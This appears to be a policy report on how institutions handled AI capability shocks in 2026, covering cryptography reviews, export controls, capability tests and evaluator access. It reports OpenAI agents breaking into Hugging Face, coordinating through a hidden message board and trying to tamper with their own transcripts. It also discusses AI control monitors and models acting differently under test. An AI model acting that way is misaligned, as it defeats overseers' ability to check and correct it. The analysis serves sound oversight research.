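Technology does help to explain the events of June. The Wall Street Journal linked the halt in publication to models such as Mythos that can carry out cyberattacks. Once a model could threaten banks and power grids, the Treasury and the security agencies wanted a say in testing it, and some of the centre's role passed to them. This bypass followed a jump in capabilities that made testing more important, but officials chose which agencies would benefit. The White House could instead have given the centre more staff and a part in the discussions, as Britain had done with AISI.

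The jump also increased the need for oversight. The US centre's appropriation would have bought far more scrutiny when companies released a few chatbots a year than it does now that they run thousands of agents. This overload is better evidence than the departures that fast progress can weaken oversight.

Two countries are too few to settle how much each cause matters. Most frontier companies are American, so testing threatens larger business interests in the United States than in Britain. Kosar also notes that civil servants do more of the policy work in parliamentary systems, which may make it easier to build an expert body. No leading American company has withdrawn its cooperation from AISI. If one did, Britain's extra staff and money would be of limited use, because no British law obliges the company to let AISI see its next model.

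## How institutions handled sudden AI advances in 2026

Budgets and staff numbers measure an overseer's resources, but not how well it copes when AI suddenly does something new. Five episodes from 2026 offer small tests of that. Two of them concern mathematical research rather than the safety of AI models, but they are relevant because a limited number of experts had to judge AI-produced work, which is close to what an AI overseer does.

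### A conference with twice as many papers

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is a leading conference in theoretical computer science, where researchers mostly prove theorems about what computers can do efficiently. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to solve an important open problem in the field without understanding it. The organisers feared that they would receive more papers than they could properly discuss, and that some speakers could not answer basic questions about their own results. Feige had already observed in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* (August 2026) that work done almost entirely by AI was reaching the standard of major conferences more often.

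The conference's 99-member committee voted for new rules, which it calls experiments. Nobody may be an author on more than five submissions. Authors must put their names on their papers, post them publicly and disclose any substantial use of AI. They must also record a 20- to 30-minute video in which one of them explains the work.

Submissions to STOC roughly doubled despite the rules. The public list shows 1,665 papers, compared with about 800 in each of the previous two years. The organisers had expected 1,200 to 1,600. If the committee shared the papers equally, each member would be responsible for about 17, compared with eight if there had been 800. A limit of five papers per author restrains prolific authors, but AI also lets more people write papers. Even more papers might have arrived without the rules.

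The videos help reviewers quickly judge whether authors understand their work. Watching all of them once would take at least 555 hours, or about six hours per committee member, whereas checking a single long proof can take days. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers don't have to watch the videos but may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. This saves reviewers time, but good mathematicians who explain things badly could have their papers rejected.

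A flood of papers is worse if the new authors do not review. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, found that about 20 per cent of its 2026 submissions had no author serving as a reviewer. The organisers rejected a quarter of these without a full review and accepted the others at about half the rate of papers whose authors did review. Yet many of them were excellent, so banning such papers would exclude good work.

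STOC's committee is overloaded because it has twice as much to judge as before with the same level of expertise. Authors will not hear the decisions until 1 February 2027, so nobody yet knows how well the committee coped.

### An encryption panel with two weeks' notice

Much of the encryption on the internet depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly on ordinary computers. A large quantum computer could solve many of them, so NIST has published replacement standards. Two of these, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some lattice problems that an unreleased Claude model had found.

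The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 cryptographers, published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) the same day. The panel concluded that the attack fell far short of breaking the standards and recommended that organisations keep switching to them. Three days later NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

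These responses took longer than the public dates suggest. Anthropic had sent its findings to several of the panel's members on 16 November, two weeks before publication. It also gave drafts to the US government, according to its statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026).

The panel's most useful work was explaining what "faster" meant. The new algorithm's running time grows more slowly than that of earlier attacks as the lattice gets bigger. If the number of components in the lattice stays fixed, the running time is n^O(log n), where n is the size of each component. As an invented example, suppose an older attack takes 2^n steps and the new one takes n^(16 log₂ n). At n = 4,096, the new attack would be much faster, taking 2^2304 steps instead of 2^4096. But at n = 256, the size both standards use, it would be much slower, taking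 2^1024 steps instead of 2^256.

CIRG estimated that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the weakest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The stronger versions use more components but keep n at 256, so they stay outside the range where the new method has an advantage.

Experts still drew different lessons. Aaronson (2026), a specialist in quantum computing, agreed that the algorithm was impractical. But he wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that some of the main replacements for today's encryption were not really safe from quantum computers, because the mathematical problems they rely on could no longer be considered hard. CIRG expects someone to improve the attack soon, so its reassurance may not last.

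### What made the assessment quick

The panel depended on expertise that had taken years to build. NIST began its search for quantum-resistant standards in 2016 and published the first three in 2024. One panel member, Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, helped design two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. People who design such standards can judge an attack quickly, but they also have a stake in the result. Many panel members had attended a workshop on lattices at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in mid-November, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), so Anthropic did not have to search for them.

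Anthropic also published its main claims in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, according to Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*. This could save reviewers a lot of time, judging by an earlier discovery. In July, Anthropic announced an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate* reports that Claude developed the attack in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

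Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, points out that a correct proof does not settle what an algorithm means for security. The Lean code could confirm how the algorithm's running time grows, but someone still had to work out the cost of attacking a real system. The panel used AI models to improve the attack and estimate that cost, so AI helped the reviewers with work it had also created.

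Another response looked even quicker because those responding had advance notice. In July Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that NIST was considering as a standard. HAWK's designers withdrew it 17 hours after the public disclosure. They had known about the attack since June, according to qtonicquantum, a newsletter on quantum security.

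The November notice was less orderly. Rumours that AI had broken encryption spread for days before the papers appeared. According to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a draft, asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left people like him to reassure the public. The institutions had the expertise to judge the mathematics but no agreed way to tell people that an assessment was under way.

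### Secret findings and slow repairs

On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office announced that AI companies had privately reported discoveries affecting encryption already in use. The agencies saw no immediate, widespread threat. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) stresses that these discoveries are separate from the published lattice papers. NIST's statement does not identify the affected algorithms, and, as Soghoian understands it, the experts who know are sworn to secrecy.

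Other specialists had to guess what the discovery was. One inferred from the algorithms in the NSA's advice that it might be a way to break a common type of encryption with ordinary computers. Secrecy may give organisations time to protect themselves, but it also prevents most cryptographers from checking the government's judgement. The success of the open assessment in November is therefore no evidence of how well institutions are handling the secret findings.

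Replacing encryption takes much longer than assessing an attack on it. A June memo requires US agencies to protect their most important systems with new key-exchange methods by the end of 2030 and new digital signatures by the end of 2031, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. Most other systems have until 2035. After the December announcements, NIST promised a faster timetable for retiring old encryption but gave no dates, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*.

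Staff losses matter more in this slower work. A NIST official told CyberScoop that the agency had made progress on its encryption work despite recent departures, but would have a shorter queue if those people had stayed. An agency can therefore assess a new attack quickly and still lack the staff to help everyone act on the assessment.

### A government order three days after release

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and Mythos 5 mainly to organisations it had vetted. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. To make sure it complied, Anthropic blocked all of its customers. The Associated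 Press's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the order the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI.

Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, according to the German broadcaster DW. The company said its own tests had found only a few bugs, all already known. The government had not published its order when Just Security published *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, so outsiders could not compare the government's reasons with Anthropic's account.

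The government first let some trusted partners use the models, then withdrew the order on 30 June, 18 days after issuing it. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited his department's export-control bureau, which had evaluated the risk that the wrong people would get the models. Anthropic had added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

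The episode is evidence that governments can keep up with AI companies, since a department took a major model off the market within three days. The department could act that quickly because it already had export powers and a few senior officials were willing to use them. The decision bypassed technical oversight, and the government's own testing centre reportedly had little influence on it.

Export law was also poorly suited to the problem Anthropic described. It controls who receives a technology, but any user can exploit a flaw in a model's safeguards. The order would have let Americans keep using Fable, but Anthropic complied by shutting it down more widely. A regulator with power over unsafe models could have asked directly for better safeguards and tested whether they worked.

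### An investigation without legal powers

METR and Redwood Research produced much of the public account of the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Both groups already studied how AI agents behave, so they could begin without training anyone.

The two small nonprofits probably needed the model access that OpenAI donated, because agents can leave far more records than their staff could read. But the missing files described earlier left basic questions unanswered.

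Lack of access limited this investigation more than lack of expertise did. When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board can demand records from the airline and the manufacturer, but METR and Redwood could only request them in this case. OpenAI announced in November that METR and three other groups would work inside the company, an arrangement it agreed to voluntarily.

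The United States had no public investigator of AI accidents when agents became able to break into other companies' systems. The need for one grew suddenly, and private groups met part of that need. Depletion, overload and bypass don't fit this case well, because they all describe an existing institution becoming less effective.

### Tests that reached their limits

Overseers often measure AI progress with tests made up of a fixed set of tasks. A test "saturates" when the best models succeed at nearly every task. It can then show that a model has at least a certain level of ability, but not how much more it has.

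For its best-known measure of AI, METR estimates how long skilled people need for various software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In February 2026 METR put this length at about 14.5 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a plausible range of 6 to 98 hours. The top of that range is about 16 times the bottom, or four doublings. When METR introduced the measure in 2025, it found that the length was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, the uncertainty about this one model was equivalent to more than two years of progress.

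The range was so wide because METR had too few long tasks. Of its 228 tasks, only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. Long tasks are expensive to make. Suppose evaluators wanted ten tasks that each took a working month of 160 hours, and paid three experts to attempt each one. The experts would need 4,800 hours in total, or about two and a half years of work for one person. By the time the tasks were ready, models might have learned to do them.

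FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, saturated even faster. Expert mathematicians had designed the test to challenge AI for years. When its hardest tier appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of the problems. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

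Mathematicians can give AI problems that nobody has solved and let a computer check the proofs. Evaluators have no equally simple way to replace tests of whether a model could run a cyberattack or deceive its users. METR's study of Anthropic's internal data offers one alternative, but it was slow and covered only one company.

Models are also becoming harder to monitor, as the UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2026. Overseers therefore cannot count on monitoring to make up for weaker tests.

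Saturation is a form of overload. METR and Epoch AI kept their test designers, but models improved faster than the designers could write harder tests. This episode is also the most closely tied to rapid progress, since it did not require a political quarrel or staffing decision.

### Comparing the five responses

| Episode | Who had the expertise | Speed of response | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
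| Flood of theory papers | The conference's 99-member committee | New rules before the deadline; decisions three months after it | Overload |
| Attack on lattice problems | Cryptographers and NIST | Two weeks to assess; years to replace encryption | Some depletion, in the follow-up work |
| Restriction of Anthropic's models | Anthropic and the US testing centre | Three days to restrict; 18 more to lift | Bypass |
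| Hugging Face investigation | METR, Redwood Research and OpenAI | Months, with questions still open | No investigator with legal powers |
| Saturated capability tests | METR and Epoch AI | No full replacement yet | Overload |

The quickest response relied least on experts. Officials could restrict a model in three days because they did not have to publish a technical case for doing so. CIRG's response was the quickest that outsiders could check, and it depended on people who had trained long before the shock, because hiring beginners could not have produced 21 lattice experts in two weeks.

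But METR and Redwood also had trained people, and they left important questions unanswered. Unlike them, CIRG had the complete result, which Anthropic handed over before publication. Anthropic had good reason to share it, since the discovery reflected well on its model and did no immediate harm. OpenAI's investigators were examining a failure, and a company has less reason to hand over everything about its own mistakes. A quick, sound assessment seems to need both experts and access, though five episodes are too few to tell how much each contributes.

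Machine-checked proofs help with a narrower set of problems. They can settle whether a theorem is true, which prevents a long argument about the mathematics, but STOC's committee must also decide which theorems matter, and a proof checker cannot do that. Such tools could even increase the committee's workload by making correct papers easier to produce. The Hugging Face investigators had no theorem to check, only records of what the agents and their supervisors had done.

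### What a larger shock would change

The lattice experts had to assess only one set of results. If their panel needed two weeks for each major finding and AI companies produced one a week, after a year it would have assessed 26 findings and have another 26 waiting. A second panel would solve the problem, but it would need 21 more people with similar knowledge, and many of the best are already on the first. Better AI tools might shorten each assessment, but reviewers would then have to check the tools too.

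A broader shock would also create problems in several fields at once. In 2026, a conference committee could reorganise its reviewing while a second group investigated a break-in and a third studied lattices, and the three groups barely competed for staff. If one jump in capabilities affected encryption, biology and the control of AI agents in the same month, governments would need the same few AI evaluation specialists for all three, and senior officials would have to decide which danger to deal with first.

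The episodes are also a biased sample, because people heard about them only after someone published a paper, issued an order or noticed a break-in. The sample would leave out an AI system that was giving overseers wrong information if nobody had noticed. It might equally make institutions look worse than they are, because journalists seldom report problems that a competent agency dealt with early.

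Depletion is the hardest of the three problems to detect within a few weeks. If students started avoiding lattice cryptography now because Claude can find attacks, CIRG wouldn't run short of experts until its current members retired.

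## Ways to preserve, rebuild or replace lost capacity

Depletion can stay hidden for years, so measures against it have to begin while an institution still looks healthy. Overload and bypass need different remedies.

### Reserves, practice and junior posts

Governments already keep some experts in reserve. The US National Disaster Medical System signs up doctors and nurses who normally work elsewhere and makes them temporary federal employees during a disaster. An AI reserve could consist of university researchers and former government testers who get security clearances in advance and train with an agency every year. This would avoid the wait for clearance that held up CISA's recruits. But AI experts could be harder to call up than doctors, because a sudden advance in AI could make companies, universities and governments all want them at once, while a hurricane leaves most of a country's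 hospitals untouched.

Agencies could also require staff to practise without AI. Evidence from aviation suggests they should choose carefully what to practise. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still control the plane by hand, even if they rarely did so. They had more trouble tracking their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. An AI evaluator's work is more like these mental tasks than like flying by hand.

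Regular practice seems to maintain manual skill. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, asked 126 airline pilots to fly an approach by hand in a simulator. Recent practice mattered more than total experience, and pilots on long-haul fleets, who land less often, flew less precisely. However, pilots were not randomly assigned to long-haul or short-haul work.

*Optimal Training Frequency for Acquisition and Retention of High-Quality CPR Skills* (Anderson et al., 2019) reports a trial that randomly assigned people to practise resuscitation at different intervals for a year. At the end, 58 per cent of those who trained monthly performed it excellently, compared with 26 per cent of those who trained every three months and 15 per cent of those who trained once a year. Resuscitation is a short physical routine with instant feedback, so the trial cannot show how often AI evaluators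 should practise, but it suggests that an annual refresher may be too little.

Practice takes time from other work. If the invented agency reserved one day in ten for it, the lost time would equal the labour of ten of its 100 experts. Making AI advice deliberately less precise, as in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, would also keep people in practice, but they would miss more failures in the meantime.

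Protected junior posts would address the problem in Ide's model, where experts take on novices only when they need the novices' labour. In the United States, Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, already helps pay hospitals to train new doctors. An AI agency could likewise fund trainees even if a machine could do their routine work. At an assumed $150,000 each, ten trainees would cost $1.5 million a year, or 15 per cent of the US testing centre's regular appropriation. A budget cut could easily eliminate these posts, because the agency would lose little immediate output.

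The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* calls for more technical experts throughout government and faster policymaking. Fellowships already bring some technologists into government within months. Ordinary US federal hiring takes roughly 100 days. If AI progress were ten times faster than today, that would be enough time for almost three years of progress at the current pace. Faster hiring would help with a moderate acceleration, but in an extreme one, agencies would depend mostly on the people they already had.

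### Plans that start on a signal

Planning ahead could save more time than hiring faster. Chan and colleagues argue that an intelligence explosion would move too fast for normal policymaking, so governments should prepare their responses beforehand and activate them as evidence arrives. They recommend emergency plans for job losses, international conflict and loss of control over AI, with war games to rehearse some of the decisions.

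Such plans need indicators, and Chan and colleagues want companies to report how much of their research AI does, how quickly algorithms become more efficient, and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. The spending figures would help outsiders estimate how much progress additional research effort produces. Existing reporting laws either do not adequately cover AI research inside companies or do not specify which indicators to report.

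Choosing a threshold is harder. If a plan took effect when AI progress reached twice its earlier pace, officials could not have told whether Anthropic had met the threshold in October, because METR's plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times. A sensible plan would let officials take cheap, reversible steps, such as calling up reserve staff, on weak evidence, but require stronger evidence before they stopped a company's research.

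In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, look for measures worth taking even if automated AI research proves harmless. They treat state capacity, meaning the government's ability to understand this research and respond to it, as a separate need from transparency. The distinction matters because reports do not help an agency that has nobody to interpret them.

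Fist and colleagues want companies to voluntarily publish more of the science behind AI progress, and they want Congress to require companies to disclose incidents and how they manage risks. One bill they discuss, the FRONTIER Act, would give developers 72 hours to report critical incidents, including those involving models used only inside the company. Someone would have to read each report, so a law that requires reports without funding analysts could worsen overload.

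### Slowing AI development

Governments could also reduce overload by slowing the work that causes it. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Congress require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build the next one. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that a qualified agency could extend the proposed wait, and that Anthropic already waits 14 days before using new frontier models this way, except for safety work.

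A fixed wait would slow AI development by a larger percentage as research sped up. Suppose each model does most of the work of building its successor. If development takes 180 days, a 75-day wait lengthens the cycle to 255 days and cuts the pace by 29 per cent. If AI shortens development to 20 days, the same wait cuts the pace by 79 per cent. Even with instant development, a company could build only about six such models a year with a 60-day wait, or four with a 90-day wait.

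The real effect would be smaller, because older models could continue the research during the wait. Companies might also split a large improvement into several small ones to avoid triggering the rule. But the time would be useful. METR's study of Anthropic's internal data took 11 weeks, which would fit into a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one. The institute in the earlier example would still be too slow, because it needs six months to develop a new test.

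Slowing AI development has drawbacks. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, recalls that his father died of a disease that medicine learned to cure a few years later. If AI speeds up medical research, slowing it could mean that other patients die before a cure is found. A slowdown could also reduce the American lead. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's view that US companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If each 90-day wait set US companies back by the full 90 days and China did not slow down, two to four waits would use up that lead. Fist and colleagues are unsure whether slowing down would do more good than harm. They would prefer to prepare thresholds now and, if AI crosses one, encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work and to spreading the benefits of existing AI.

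Others think the wait would be too weak a measure. Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI that people cannot control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

### An agency with legal powers

Extra time would not stop officials or companies from bypassing technical overseers. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) proposes a new expert agency to enforce rules on AI testing, transparency, competition and data protection. The paper uses "regulatory debt" for the problems that build up when governments apply old laws to new technologies, and gives the export order against Anthropic in June as one example.

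Some AI executives favour an industry body instead, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. Ramzanali and Lenhart reply that FINRA works only because it enforces laws passed by Congress and is supervised by a government agency. Without such laws or supervision, an AI version would have little power over a company that ignored it.

Regulators would need technical methods as well as legal powers to oversee AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that a plan from OpenAI describes limits on state laws in far more detail than how to measure dangerous capabilities or who would assess them. A regulator created under such a plan might override state rules before it had working tests of its own.

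A new agency takes time to build. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, the bureau opened a year later, and the Senate did not confirm a director until 2013. In February 2025 an acting director told staff to stop nearly all their work. Legal powers can protect an agency from uncooperative companies, but not from leaders who halt its work.

An AI law would also need political support. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to end a filibuster. But Trump opposes binding AI rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives, so they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 40 in the House. Wiblin considers mandatory incident reports and whistleblower protections more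 likely to attract that many votes.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Embedded evaluators, who work inside an AI company but belong to an outside organisation, could start work before Congress acts. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants outsiders to understand its systems as well as it does. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms of METR's access, and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms OpenAI agreed with Apollo Research.

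| | METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | Apollo Research at OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | OpenAI can withhold material for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
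| Redactions | Narrow ones; Anthropic cannot veto findings | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Evaluator's reply | May publicly question a redaction without revealing what it hides | May explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

Anthropic gives METR the best terms it offers any evaluator. Evaluators on its lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, do narrower studies and need the company's approval to publish. Evaluators on the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

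OpenAI also has agreements with METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in one large training run, and Transluce will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI tests its models' alignment. Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The blogger thezvi points out that none of these projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

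Several safety researchers say the programme falls short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with staff who are not on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI replies that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects its relationships with the assessors to deepen.

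The new terms are still an improvement for outside evaluators. In June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR (2026) published about GPT-5.6 Sol. The main weakness of the new terms is that companies still decide which evaluators get access and on what conditions. If a company ended an agreement after a damaging report, no US law would require it to restore the evaluators' access.

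### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for this work but thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year, 20 times the US testing centre's appropriation. That money could train many new evaluators but could also draw existing ones away from government.

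An experiment in India suggests that auditors report more honestly when the companies they audit do not pay them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports on 473 factories in Gujarat that normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a randomly selected group, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Rechecking an evaluator's judgement of an AI system would also be harder than repeating a pollution measurement.

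Regulators can take industry money without letting companies choose their inspectors. Nuclear plant operators pay fees that fund most of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which places its own inspectors at their plants. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic has proposed a system that would rate AI evaluators and assign them to companies. But Ramzanali and Lenhart report that a draft bill Anthropic privately shared with legislators would have let developers pay their own evaluators. After criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite parts of the draft.

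Critics of Anthropic's wider proposals fear regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the companies they are meant to restrain. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic is winning the AI race and objects to letting the industry police itself. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that rules only large companies can afford would keep out competitors. Limiting the rules to frontier developers would spare small firms at first but could still make it harder for them to reach the frontier. Chan and colleagues also warn that a government could use badly designed powers to slow every company except one it favoured. Published criteria and court appeals would make such favouritism harder, though appeals would slow an emergency order.

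### Adapting society to AI

Oversight inside companies can't prevent every harm, because capabilities spread and safeguards fail. Bernardi and colleagues therefore ask how society could reduce the damage from an AI capability that people already have. In their framework, society can make a harmful use less likely, stop it from causing an initial harm, or limit the consequences of that harm. If hackers use AI to attack a power grid, for example, cross-border police cooperation can deter some of them, better software can stop some attacks, and backup generators can keep hospitals running if others succeed.

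Society would have to repeat this process as AI changed, checking each time whether its responses had worked. Bernardi and colleagues made nine recommendations in 2024, and governments and companies have since acted on several:

| Recommendation | Progress by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Report AI incidents | Laws in California and New York; reporting duties in the EU |
| Let outsiders examine AI companies | Embedded evaluators; Illinois audits from 2028 |
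| Release models in stages | Anthropic first gave Mythos 5 mainly to vetted organisations |
| Use AI for defence | A US government contest produced AI systems that find and repair software flaws |
| Cooperate internationally | Joint US and British model tests in 2024 |

Most of this progress helps people detect risks. Responding to risks takes longer, as the timetable for replacing encryption shows. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed public investment to make biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out. Such investments could be useful even if AI progressed slowly, and they do not depend on officials recognising a shock in time.

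Adaptation works less well when the danger comes from handing decisions to AI. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that agencies could remove harmful AI systems from important roles, but an agency could do this only if there were still people who could take over the work. They also expect that AI's work and records may become too hard for people to check, leading institutions to turn to AI auditors.

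### Could AI replace the missing experts?

An institution that loses its experts might be able to replace them with AI, if AI can do their work. Automatic monitors already check far more AI activity than people could read. Regulators also use AI. In June 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration gave its staff Elsa, a tool that summarises reports of side effects and helps to review trial plans. CNN reported the following month that employees had seen it cite studies that did not exist.

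The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in were able to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. But their report acknowledged that the agents had significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Newer models may do better, but an overseer would still need a way to tell when the models were wrong.

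AI can most safely replace experts where a simple program can check the result. Nobody has to trust the AI that wrote a proof in Lean, for example, although people still have to check that the theorem matches what they meant to prove. Such proofs can also show that some software lacks a particular kind of flaw, but they can't show that it doesn't deceive its users, because nobody has a precise mathematical definition of that.

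Without such a check, people have to trust one AI's verdict on another. They can test a monitor by examining a random sample of the actions it approved. If they check *n* actions and find nothing harmful, they can be 95 per cent confident that the rate of harmful actions among approved actions is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 checks. At 50 a week, roughly the number of flagged transcripts that people review at Anthropic, that would take more than 11 years.

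Planting known failures is quicker. If a monitor caught all 300 planted failures, testers could be 95 per cent confident that it missed fewer than about 1 per cent of failures like them. But it might still miss kinds of failure that nobody had thought to plant, and models can behave differently when they recognise a test. The records may also be unreliable. Chan and colleagues describe how some of the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face incident coordinated through a makeshift message board and tried to tamper with their own transcripts.

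Using a different AI system as the monitor reduces the risk that the two systems will share a fault or cooperate. In *AI Control* (2023), Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues used GPT-3.5, a weaker model they considered too limited to scheme, to check GPT-4's code for planted flaws. The monitor selected the most suspicious code for a small number of human checks. This still requires skilled reviewers, and a sudden leap in AI would make it less dependable because the trusted monitor would fall further behind the system it was watching.

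Human approval does not solve the problem if the person approving can no longer judge the work. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real ability to prevent it. An agency that replaced its experts with AI could create this illusion even if the AI was usually right. Its officials could still reject the AI's recommendations, but they would have little basis for deciding which ones to reject.
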